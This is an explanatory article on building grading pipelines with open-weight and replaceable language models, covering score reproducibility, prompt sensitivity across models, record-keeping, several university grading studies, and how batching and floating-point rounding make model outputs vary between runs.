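# Open-weight and replaceable language models in grading and administrative decisions

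## How a language model becomes a replaceable part of a grading system

Schools, universities and public offices use large language models to score essays, mark short answers, rank applications and support other graded decisions. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. To grade with one, an institution gives it the marking rules and a piece of work and asks for a score. The model only produces the score. Ordinary software assembles the request, reads the reply, applies the pass mark and may or may not keep a record of what happened. Engineers call the whole system a pipeline.

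Because the model handles only one step of grading, a builder can often replace it with another. Some institutions also choose a model whose files they can download and keep. Both practices reduce dependence on a single supplier, and people tend to discuss them together, but they affect a student who disputes a grade differently. The difference is easiest to see by following one answer through to its grade.

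### One answer, from rubric to result

In *GraderAssist*, Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2025) built a five-stage grader for written answers, such as a computer science student's paragraph explaining what a version control system is for, and ran it on 220 answers from undergraduates in Galati, Romania. The software first picks a rubric. For a technical question, the rubric has four criteria (accuracy, clarity, completeness and terminology), each scored from 1 to 10. The software then writes the prompt, the full text the model will receive, containing a role for the model to play, the criteria with their definitions, the question, the student's answer, and an instruction to reply only in JSON, a format of labelled fields that another program can read.

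Next, an adapter sends the prompt to the model. This layer of software lets a pipeline send the same request to different models, each of which may need it in a slightly different format. Anghel and colleagues sent every answer to six small models on a local server and to OpenAI's GPT-4 over the internet.

The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers learned in training, to score each token on the list as a possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A token with score s has a probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be picked, and by convention a temperature of 0 means always picking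 it.

Suppose the model has given our student 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, and is about to score completeness. At temperature 1, the token "5" has probability 0.55 and "4" has 0.45. Terminology will get a 6 either way, and the department passes any answer that averages 6 or more. A 5 for completeness makes the average exactly 6 and the student passes, while a 4 makes it 5.75 and the student fails. The same paragraph therefore fails in 45 runs out of 100 at temperature 1 and in about 43 at 0.7. At 0 it always passes in principle, though tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the result when two tokens are nearly tied.

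The code must now find the numbers in the reply, which is usually easy. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), which compares two ways of having models check answers against a reference, 5,686 of 7,200 verdicts were clean JSON. The code had to extract the JSON from surrounding text for another 1,512, and it recovered the last 2 by pattern matching. A worse problem is that a well-formed reply can contain a score that contradicts its explanation. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) ran many models on programming exams at KAUST, a Saudi university. Two human graders had each given one student 12 out of 12 points on the first question. One model's written explanation itemised 10 points of credit for the same work, but its score field, which is the part the code reads, contained a 0.

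After extraction, the system applies a rule (here, an average of 6), and a person may then review the result. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a marking pipeline for exam practice on Studitory, an Australian study platform with over 5,700 registered students. The pipeline runs without a person checking each mark but allows manual overrides. Habibullah and colleagues hold that human oversight is required wherever a grade has consequences. How much that oversight achieves depends on what the reviewer sees, since a reviewer shown only a 0 cannot tell what produced it.

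Their study also shows why "grader" should cover the prompt and settings as well as the model. On a 35-point exam taken by 570 students, the two human graders' totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Under a neutral prompt, totals from Mistral-Small-24B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, differed from the mean of the two humans by 3.66 points on average. Habibullah and colleagues then added three sentences to the top of the prompt, telling the model to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for work that does not run. The model's average award fell to 0.00. With the same sentences, the error of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 1.86 points to 2.75. Of 17 models with downloadable weights, 14 became badly inaccurate. On a second exam, the preamble improved 7 of the 17 because it offset some of their excess generosity. An instructor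 could easily write such a preamble, find that it works on one model, and then get badly wrong grades after switching to another.

### Who holds the model

GPT-4 is a closed hosted model. The institution sends text to computers it does not control, and the company keeps the weights. Even naming a model in the request may not guarantee which model answers. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, several vendors' model names were aliases that the vendor could switch to a different model. To detect a change, the researchers re-scored the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study.

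An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Many institutions still rent such a model from a hosting company so that they don't need their own hardware. The host then chooses the serving stack, meaning the machines, software and numerical settings used to run the weights, and may change it, but the institution can leave and run the same weights elsewhere. An institution that runs the model on its own machines holds the weights file and decides when anything changes, but it has to provide the machines and staff.

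A developer can release a model's weights without releasing its training data or training code. The European Open Source AI Index scores models separately on each of these, among other things. Fully open models, for which all three are public, include Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative and Olmo 3 from the American institute Ai2.

Mistral-7B is open-weight but not fully open. Mistral AI released it on 27 September 2023. The company's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), gives its size as 7.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) and its licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. The paper, also titled *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), describes the architecture in detail, including the list of 32,000 tokens, but not the text used to train the base model. Mistral AI states on its help pages that it does not disclose its training datasets.

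How much undocumented training data matters for grading is debatable. Liesenfeld (2025), writing about a later Mistral model released on the same terms, holds that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible". That seems too strong for grading, because a university can test Mistral-7B on its own marked exams without knowing what the model was trained on. But the university cannot rule out that the training data included a published collection of scored essays, so good agreement with the human scores in that collection is weak evidence that the model grades well.

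Mistral-7B is old and small by current standards. In October 2026 its maker, Mistral AI, announced a model with 1 trillion parameters (*Introducing Mistral Large 4*) and published the weights later that month (*Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis labels Mistral-7B obsolete and gives it 5 points on an index where comparable models have a median of 6 (*Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral 7B Instruct*). Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral 7B*, gives 30 March 2025 as the retirement date of the company's own hosted version and lists Ministral 3 8B as the successor. The card still links to the weights, which need between 4 and 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, depending on how coarsely they are rounded. Anyone who built a grader on the downloaded weights could keep running it unchanged after the retirement date.

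### What "reproducible" can mean

People who call a grading system reproducible may have any of several properties in mind, and a system can have one without the others.

Repeatability means getting the same score when the same grader scores the same work again. Our borderline student's score is not repeatable at temperature 1. Averages can hide this because they may barely change even when many individual scores do. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a model that grades other models' answers. An unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. In *ListQA* (2026), an open-weight grader running at temperature 0.7 gave 86 to 90% of items the same score in all five runs, and the averages again hardly moved. Stable averages are enough for someone ranking models, but a student receives a single outcome, which could have been different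 on another run.

Scores from two graders are comparable when they mean the same thing on the same scale. Anghel and colleagues gave seven models the same prompt and ran the six local ones at temperature 0. For accuracy on the technical questions, GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.72, while Nous-Hermes2, one of the local models, gave 7.96. With a pass mark of 6 for accuracy, an average answer would fail under GPT-4 and pass comfortably under Nous-Hermes2, even if each model gave it the same score every time. Anghel and colleagues treated GPT-4 as the expert reference, so their figures show a difference in severity but not which model was closer to a lecturer's judgement.

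Independent reproduction means that an outsider uses the preserved materials and gets the same score as the institution. This is feasible with Mistral-7B on a local machine if the institution kept the necessary materials. It is no longer feasible with a closed hosted model once the company shuts the model down, even if the scores were consistent until then.

A grading system is auditable if a reviewer can establish how a score came about and test whether it was sound. For the student who got 12 points from both humans and 0 in the score field, an outsider with the same weights, prompt and settings would most likely reproduce the mistaken 0. A reviewer who has the model's full reply can see the 10 itemised points beside the 0 and send the paper back, even if the model no longer exists. In two sets of results that Habibullah and colleagues checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions scored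 0 came with an explanation that awarded partial credit. The explanation is still limited evidence, because it is also generated text and not a log of what caused the score. Habibullah and colleagues had to change the preamble and rerun the models to find out that it caused the mistaken zeros.

### What to save

Researchers who use models as graders have begun to publish lists of what to record. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a reporting template that covers the model's version, the date of access, the sampling settings, the final prompt and the processing of scores. *JudgeArena* (2026) is software that writes much of such a record automatically. Put together with the practice of the other studies, they suggest that reconstructing one score takes the following:

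- The input as the model received it. Habibullah and colleagues stripped all plots and training logs from the students' files before grading, so the submitted file alone would mislead a reviewer.
- The rubric, including any part that a model wrote. The pipeline of Xu and colleagues generates marking criteria for each question and stores them, with timestamps for the intermediate steps.
- The full prompt, word for word. JudgeArena keeps a hash of its prompt templates, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does. A hash reveals that a prompt has changed but cannot bring back the old wording.
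- A hash of the weights. The name "Mistral 7B" covers a base version and an instruction-following version, each of which people run at several levels of rounding. For a hosted model the nearest substitute is the exact identifier, any version the provider returns, and the date of the call.
- The settings, with defaults written out. The main runs in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges* left the temperature to the providers, and the researchers had not verified what the providers' defaults were.
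- The serving stack. Habibullah and colleagues name the software, its minimum version and the type of graphics processor, and warn that exact bit-for-bit repetition is still out of reach.
- The raw output, before any extraction, along with failures and retries. The checklist in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes replies that the code could not read.
- The extraction code and the pass rule, in the version that ran.
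- Every human change: the old score, the new one, who made the change and why.

An institution that uses a closed hosted model can save nearly all of this, but not the weights, and it usually learns little about the serving stack. European Union law also imposes record-keeping duties for systems that grade students.

### Two separate choices

An institution's ability to replace the model depends on how it builds the pipeline: whether there is an adapter, whether the extraction code can handle replies from more than one model, and whether the prompt relies on behaviour specific to one model. The availability of downloadable weights depends instead on the model's maker and the licence, so a model can be replaceable without having downloadable weights, or the reverse.

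Xu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's gpt-5 with the smaller gpt-5-nano, neither of which can be downloaded. The swap took little work but changed the marking somewhat. On 37 questions that a tutor had marked, one measure of agreement with the tutor stayed about the same and another fell. A department might instead download Mistral-7B but write its prompt, extraction code and pass mark so closely around that model that switching to another would require a rebuild. The six local models that Anghel and colleagues use are both downloadable and replaceable, while a company's hosted model wired directly into a pipeline is neither.

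An adapter lets a university leave a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a model, but it doesn't put the new model's scores on the old scale. If the university keeps the old model's weights, it can run last year's grader again on a disputed answer, as long as someone maintains a machine and software that can load them. The weights don't help it move to a better grader, which it will probably want to do if its model is as old as Mistral-7B.

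## University graders built on Mistral-7B and other local models

A university that wants to keep its own copy of a grading model has to choose among models it can download, and most departments can run only the smaller ones. It is hard to tell from the literature how much this limit reduces accuracy, because studies use different tasks and measures of agreement. The share of rubric criteria matched in one course cannot be compared with an error in exam points in another. The useful comparisons are those within a single study.

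### Feedback on data science reports

Abbas and Atwell (2025), in *Cognitive Computing with Large Language Models for Student Assessment Feedback*, used Mistral-7B to comment on 15 reports by master's students at a British university, each mixing Python code with prose. They gave the same task to CodeLlama-7B, a model of the same size that Meta specialised for code.

Abbas and Atwell started with a trial on an invented report, which let them include OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini without sending it any student's work. GPT-4o-mini could handle the full report with only a short list of criteria, and it returned clean text. The two local models gave inconsistent comments on the full report and sometimes didn't finish. They also confused classes the student had written with classes from a standard library, and left pieces of the prompt in their replies. Abbas and Atwell therefore split each report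 into four parts, wrote longer prompts that explained such distinctions, and added code to tidy the output. The model had to name one strength and one weakness for each item in the rubric.

After these changes Mistral-7B did fairly well. Abbas and Atwell took human feedback as the reference and measured precision P (the share of the model's points that were correct) and recall R (the share of the reference points it found). They combined the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 when both are perfect. Counted over all points, Mistral-7B's F1 was 0.85 on the project plan, 0.93 on the code, 0.88 on the outcomes and 0.99 on the conclusion. CodeLlama-7B scored about the same except on the project plan, where it got 0.77, and it struggled with three reports that had more than 6,000 words of code. The paper also averages the scores report by report, but some of these averages can't be right if they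 all cover the same reports. For Mistral-7B on code, the average F1 is 0.92 while average precision and recall are both 0.84, and an average F1 cannot exceed the midpoint of average precision and average recall.

These results cover only comments, and a model that gives sound advice on plot labels can still be unable to judge whether a report deserves 58 or 68. Abbas and Atwell did not run a closed model on the 15 real reports, so it is unknown what they lost by staying with Mistral-7B. They preferred local models because a university can keep student data on its own machines, although they ran their experiments on Google's cloud.

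A weak model probably does the least harm when it comments on drafts. *AI-Generated Formative Feedback for Engineering Lab Reports* (Pyle, Ross and Nassehi, 2026) describes such a use at the University of Bristol. A locally deployed model commented on draft lab reports by first-year engineering students who had opted in, and the students then discussed the comments in small groups. One aim was to teach them to read such output critically.

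### The Masaryk pipeline

*Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský, 2027) describes a study at Masaryk University in Brno in which local models assigned points to student work from a cybersecurity course. Students in teams of three played the incident response team of a fictitious university under a phishing attack, and each team wrote two documents. The 105 students who consented made up 35 teams.

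The first document was a plain-text executive summary worth four points. A team earned one point for mentioning the two incident reports it had received, and one each for saying that it had contacted the affected users and reset their passwords, that it had disabled the phishing site, and that it had issued a security advisory. The second document was the advisory itself, a PDF worth five points, with one each for a screenshot of the phishing email, a screenshot of the phishing website, and the sender's address, and up to two for having all the required sections with meaningful content. Instructors had graded everything by hand, and the lead instructor had checked their grades.

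Kafle and colleagues tested four text models: Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. They ran them on a graphics card from 2018, a recent laptop and an affordable desktop card, with 12 to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Because these models received only text, a separate model, LLaVA 7B, first described each screenshot in the advisories, and the text model graded the description along with the rest of the document. A machine without a graphics card could not complete the advisories.

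The paper's abstract gives accuracies of up to 97% for the text-only reports and up to 94% for the advisories. Both figures match the best result on a single criterion, not on whole reports. Gemma 3 achieved both results, correctly grading 34 of 35 summaries on whether the team had disabled the phishing site and 33 of 35 advisories on the sender's address.

Grading a whole report correctly is harder than grading a single criterion. On the desktop card, Mistral-7B matched the instructors on the four summary criteria in 25, 31, 28 and 31 of the 35 cases. It matched them on all four criteria for between 10 and 25 teams, depending on how much its 25 errors overlapped. The instructors' rubric is all-or-nothing on most criteria, so a small misreading loses a full point.

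The models did worst where they had to combine several parts of a document. All four small models scored between 69% and 71% on whether the summary mentioned both incident reports. If 24 of the 35 teams had earned that point, a program that gave it to every team would also have scored 69%. On the advisory's sections, which were worth 0, 1 or 2 points, the best result was 54% and Mistral-7B got between 29% and 31%, while random guessing would average 33%. Images were another weakness. Mistral-7B matched the instructors on the phishing email's screenshot in 29 advisories on the 2018 card but only 19 on the laptop, though each machine was tested in only one run.

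Kafle and colleagues conclude that small models can equal or beat a large one. Their large model, gpt-oss-120b, is also open-weight, and they ran it on a data-centre card, so the study compares model sizes rather than open and closed models. The result is shaky even for size, because the large model matched the instructors on the incident reports in only 46% of summaries. A capable model that does worse than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question has probably applied the criterion differently from the instructors, and a clearer prompt might fix that.

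The paper recommends using the pipeline to produce a first set of scores and flag the reports that need a closer look, while leaving the final decision to the instructor. The evidence supports this use better than it supports the claims in the abstract.

### Open and closed models on the same exams

Habibullah and colleagues gave closed and open-weight models the same prompts and the same papers from two computer-science exams at KAUST, which allows a comparison that Leeds and Brno do not. Two people had independently marked every paper. The table shows the average distance between a model's total and the mean of the two human totals. "Strict" means that the prompt began with the harsh three-sentence preamble described earlier.

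| Grader | Weights | First exam (35 points), neutral | First exam, strict | Second exam (about 65 points), neutral | Second exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not run |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | closed | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |
| GLM-4-32B | open | 2.85 | 9.66 | 8.03 | 12.18 |
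| Qwen3-Coder-480B | open | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | open | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | open | 5.68 | 7.92 | 6.88 | 7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | open | 7.49 | 20.29 | 4.57 | 13.24 |
| The two humans, from each other | | 2.61 | | 5.13 | |

On the first exam, under the neutral prompt, the best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an error of 1.64 points, while the 17 open-weight models ranged from 2.85 to 7.49. Mistral-Small-24B's error was about two points out of 35 larger than Gemini 3 Flash's, and about the same as Claude Opus 5's. Many other open and closed models also had similar errors.

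The comparison with the two humans is a little too kind to the models. Averaging two markers cancels some of their individual noise, which makes the average an easier target than either person. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test. With A for the model's total and G₁ and G₂ for the human ones, they computed for each student

d = ½(|A − G₁| + |A − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

and averaged it over the exam. A negative result means that the model disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash got −0.54, GPT-5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from a human marker, and Claude Opus 5 was worse than one at +1.13.

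The most alarming number in the table is Mistral-Small-24B's 26.03. It equals the average mark the human graders gave, because the model gave everyone zero. An instructor could not have predicted this from the model's respectable 3.66 under the neutral prompt.

A university also could not have picked its open model from the results of a different exam. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the worst of the 17 models on the first exam and close to the best on the second. Across all 17, the correlation between a model's errors on the two exams was −0.07, or practically none.

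Open models did better in an older comparison, *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025). Six models graded written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana in the winter of 2024/25, and the grades counted unless a student asked for a human review. On 670 answers that teaching assistants had also graded, five of the six models matched the assistants' judgments on 85% to 90% of the rubric criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only closed model, did about as well as the larger open ones.

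The sixth model, Llama 8B, scored 75%. It was the only one close to Mistral-7B in size, so the study did not show that a small local model can match larger ones. The strongest open model on hard questions had 405 billion parameters, and few departments could run it even with its weights coarsely rounded.

Later work changes the picture in two ways. The best closed graders that Habibullah and colleagues tested in 2026 are well ahead of untrained open ones, at least on long programming exams. And the prompts in Ljubljana contained up to ten answers that assistants had already graded, which may have helped the open models most. On the first KAUST exam, two worked examples per question cut the error of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 4.50 to 3.34, but that of Gemini Flash-Lite only from 3.34 to 3.03. (The marks in those examples came from Gemini 3 Flash.)

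### What a hosted frontier model offers

For a department with a difficult exam and nobody to look after a server, this evidence favours one of the better hosted models.

The advantage of proprietary models is clearest on hard material. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) graded scans of a short electronics quiz, handwritten in Slovenian with hand-drawn circuits. Their pipeline converts the lecturer's handwritten solution to text, checks which questions the student answered, grades each answer three times and merges the results with another model call. With GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, exam grades differed from the lecturer's by about 8 points out of 100 on average, with almost no bias in either direction. Mistral 3's grades were much further off and systematically too high.

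That test covered one quiz in a class of about 15 and used one lecturer's grades as the reference. GPT-4o, which is closed but older, also did badly, so a model's age may matter as much as whether its weights are open. Perš and colleagues used Mistral 3 through OpenRouter, a hosted service, so they did not test it on a university's own machine. The better models still needed supervision because the three gradings were at least 40 points apart for about one paper in six.

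Hosted models also take less work to instruct. GPT-4o-mini needed only a few lines of instructions, while Mistral-7B needed a page of rules and a clean-up program. On the first KAUST exam, Habibullah and colleagues found no part of the standard prompt whose removal reliably improved a closed model. The strict preamble made GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade somewhat more harshly, but both kept grading. Editing prompts without testing them is much safer with these models than with Mistral-Small-24B.

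Small models run on a graphics card that a department may already own, but Habibullah and colleagues ran their open models on a machine with four data-centre graphics cards, and the largest models needed eight. Some public institutions share such machines, and an instructor who rents a hosted model doesn't need one.

Hosted models are not always more accurate than local ones. Gemini Flash-Lite, the low-cost tier, had an error of 17.86 on the second KAUST exam with the lenient preamble, slightly worse than Mistral-Small-24B with the strict one. Using a hosted model also means sending student work outside the university. Perš and colleagues had students write a registration number instead of their name, and Abbas and Atwell did not give the hosted model any real reports.

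### Why a working prompt fails on another model

An adapter does not control how a new model responds to the wording of a prompt. Two models can receive identical text and both return well-formed scores, and the software cannot detect that one set is useless. It could not detect the problem with the zeros from Mistral-Small-24B, for example, because each was a valid number in the right field.

Part of the trouble is that people tune a prompt to offset the biases of one particular model. On the second KAUST exam, Qwen3-Coder-480B over-marked by 9.5 points on average under the neutral prompt. The strict preamble lowered its marks and cut its error from 10.10 to 6.04, so an instructor would have had good reason to keep it. If the department then switched to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which runs on far less hardware, and kept the preamble, the error would rise to 13.24. The smaller model hardly over-marked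 to begin with, and its error under the neutral prompt was 4.57, lower than the larger model's under either prompt. Excluding one model that gave every student zero, Habibullah and colleagues found a correlation of −0.73 between how much a model over-marked under the neutral prompt and how much the preamble raised its error.

Models also react to different sentences in the preamble. Habibullah and colleagues tested combinations of these sentences on the first exam. Telling Mistral-Small-24B that it was a harsh teaching assistant raised its error only to 5.62. Adding the order to award the minimum defensible score raised it to 10.33, while adding the ban on partial credit instead made the model stop grading. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the order to award the minimum hurt grading more than the ban did. Tone hardly mattered, since Mistral-Small-24B's error was still 25.05 when they changed "harsh"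 to "fair" and kept the other two sentences.

Habibullah and colleagues treat the cause of this as an open question. One guess is that the ban on partial credit contradicts the rubric, which awards points for parts of a task, and that some models follow only the ban. If so, removing the detailed breakdown of points from the prompt should help. Habibullah and colleagues tried this on five models, and all five got worse, most by more than a point.

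Including a model solution in the prompt can make grading less accurate. On the first exam, removing it cut the error of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 7.49 to 3.12, apparently because Qwen had been taking off marks for harmless differences such as different variable names. The same change raised the error of Gemini Flash-Lite from 3.34 to 4.13. On the second exam, it made almost no difference to Qwen's error.

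Models are harder to compare fairly when the researchers developed their prompts on one of them. When Perš and colleagues removed the lecturer's solution, GPT-5.2's average difference from the lecturer grew from 7.8 to 10.2 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's grew only from 7.9 to 8.6. They suggest that the pipeline suits GPT-5.2 better because they worked mainly with GPT-5 models. With a bare prompt, both models were far too generous, so some of Mistral 3's generosity may come from guidance written for another model. To limit the same problem, Poličar and colleagues in Ljubljana stopped after one round of correcting their rubrics against GPT-4o, because further rounds would have fitted the rubrics to that model and to their sample of answers.

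More elaborate prompting does not remove the problem. For the first 100 students, Habibullah and colleagues kept the strict preamble but asked for each line of the rubric separately, which reduced Mistral-Small-24B's error only from 27.25 to 26.27. They then had the model grade each question once with the strict prompt and once with the neutral one, and settle the differences in a third call. The error fell to 3.13, compared with 3.59 for the neutral prompt alone. Of the other three models they tried, Llama 3.1 8B also did slightly better with this method than with the neutral prompt alone (7.46 against 7.73), but the other two did worse. The method also takes three calls instead of one. After changing models, a department has little choice but to test the prompt again on papers that people have marked.

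### Training a local model on past marks

Marked papers can be used to train a grader as well as test it. Habibullah and colleagues used about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams to train five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which leaves the downloaded weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They held back the answers from a fifth of the students to test the trained models.

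On the held-back papers from the first exam, training reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's error from 6.60 to 1.84 points, while the two human markers differed by 2.83. The strict preamble had raised the untrained model's error to 12.00, but the trained model's error stayed at 1.84. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest initial error of the five models, 7.99, and ended at 2.01. All five finished between 1.75 and 2.01, so neither size nor initial accuracy made much difference after training. On the stricter test against individual markers, the trained models did better than a human in nine of ten combinations of model and exam, and equally well in the tenth.

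This is the best evidence that a university can use a small local model without giving up much accuracy. Mistral-7B was not among the five models, but others of about its size were. Training them requires many reliable marks. The training set for the first exam came from 456 students whose papers two people had each graded, far more than a course with 35 teams can provide. Marks from another course help, but less. Training on the first exam alone reduced the five models' average error on the second from 7.95 to 5.36, roughly the difference between two human graders, whereas training on the second exam itself reduced it to 3.54. Both exams came from the same university, so it is not known how much training on one university's marks would help at another. Some instructions could still make the trained models less accurate. A lenient preamble, for example, raised the error of Qwen3-Coder-30B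 on the second exam from 3.45 to 5.26.

Training also makes the grader harder to replace. The additional weights work only with the model they were trained on, so a department that moves to a newer model has to train again. The department should therefore keep the marked papers, which it needs for retraining, as carefully as the weights.

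## Scoring the same answer twice with the same model

A student who disputes a grade may ask the department to grade the paper again. If the department still has the same model, prompt and settings, the student would expect the same score.

Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, tested repeated scoring in a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. Their pipeline grades notebooks, which are documents that combine code, plots and written analysis. They took 23 submissions to one homework assignment and graded the whole set five times with each of four hosted OpenAI models.

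| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest gap between one student's highest and lowest total | Cost of grading the class once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 1.0 points | $2.41 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 3.0 points | $0.51 |
| gpt-5 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 5.0 points | $3.62 |
| gpt-5-mini | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 6.5 points | $0.61 |

The two gpt-5 models could not be set to a temperature below 1, so their software sampled tokens at random. Hajizada and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this. The gpt-5 models also reason at length before they answer, which gives each run more chances to diverge, and the test did not separate the two causes. Because the test used five runs, a single regrade would change fewer totals than the table suggests.

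When software draws tokens at random, an operator can often make the draws repeat by fixing the seed, the starting point of the random numbers. This works only if the probabilities are also the same each time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a seed usually cannot remove differences that arise inside a managed service.

Such differences also affect graders that do not sample at random. gpt-4.1 can run at temperature 0, yet it gave 8 of the 23 students more than one total. Outsiders can't trace the cause of those eight cases because they can't inspect OpenAI's serving stack. Researchers have traced the same behaviour in open-weight models, where it starts with the way computers add numbers.

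### Why the order of addition matters

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of a sum can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives a short example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The format used here holds about 16 decimal digits. Writing 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22, so the computer drops the 0.1, and subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0. On the second line, the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. The article also takes eight numbers that should add up to zero, sums them in random orders, and gets 102 different results.

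Language models usually work with far fewer digits. BF16, a common format for running them, keeps 8 binary digits, which is between two and three decimal ones. Suppose a grader is about to write a student's mark for accuracy, and the tokens "7" and "8" are almost tied. The model gets each token's score by adding up thousands of terms. Three terms and three-digit arithmetic are enough to show what can go wrong:

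| Order of calculation | Score of "7": 12.3 + 0.04 + 0.04 | Score of "8": 12.4 − 0.04 − 0.04 | Token picked at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no rounding | 12.38 | 12.32 | 7 |
| Left to right, rounding each time | 12.3 | 12.4 | 8 |
| Small terms first, then the large one | 12.4 | 12.3 | 7 |

If the student has 6, 5 and 5 on the other three criteria and needs an average of 6 to pass, the 7 gives an average of 5.75 and the 8 gives 6, so whether the student passes depends on the order in which the machine added the terms.

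Such small errors matter only near a tie. If the scores of two candidate tokens differ by g, the first has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and a small change δ in g moves p by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.06 in g moves a probability of 0.5 by 1.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.06 percentage points. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) found this pattern when they ran the same prompts 50 times on four kinds of processor. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. Model size made little difference.

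A different token early in a reply can change everything after it, because the model continues from its own text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how unstable an output is. A grading pipeline could save the probabilities at the position of the score and send near ties to a person. This would catch the 7 and 8 above, but could miss a score that depends on a near tie in the explanation written before it.

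### How other people's requests change a score

Rounding explains why adding numbers in a different order gives a different result, but not why the order changes between two runs on the same machine. Many engineers blame parallel cores, which may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models. The calculations that produce a model's text don't normally need additions whose order depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card gave exactly the same result every time.

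The article traces the problem to the other requests on the server. To save time, a server processes several requests together as a batch. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the requests. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added.

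Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a student's grade can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment, but not on what they write.

Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a graphics card, for the three kinds of operation where this happens, so that each sum follows the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case is attention, in which the model combines information from different positions in the text. The usual software divides this work into as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the card's cores busy, so a text of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, so it splits the same text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

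To test the kernels, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. With the ordinary software it got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. These replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With the new kernels all 1,000 replies were the same.

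The kernels slow the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics card, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. An overnight job that runs 60% longer is hardly a problem for a university that grades a few hundred papers at the end of term. The delay matters more to a company that serves thousands of customers at once, which may be one reason to expect hosted models to stay unrepeatable unless customers ask for repeatable output.

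A result from these kernels still depends on the type of graphics card and the software version. A university that replaces its server might no longer be able to reproduce last year's scores exactly.

### Moving to another graphics card

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the hardware affects a model's output. They ran four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which varied the type of graphics card (two types), the number of cards (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). They repeated the tests in the number formats BF16, FP16 (which keeps 11 binary digits) and FP32 (which keeps 24 binary digits).

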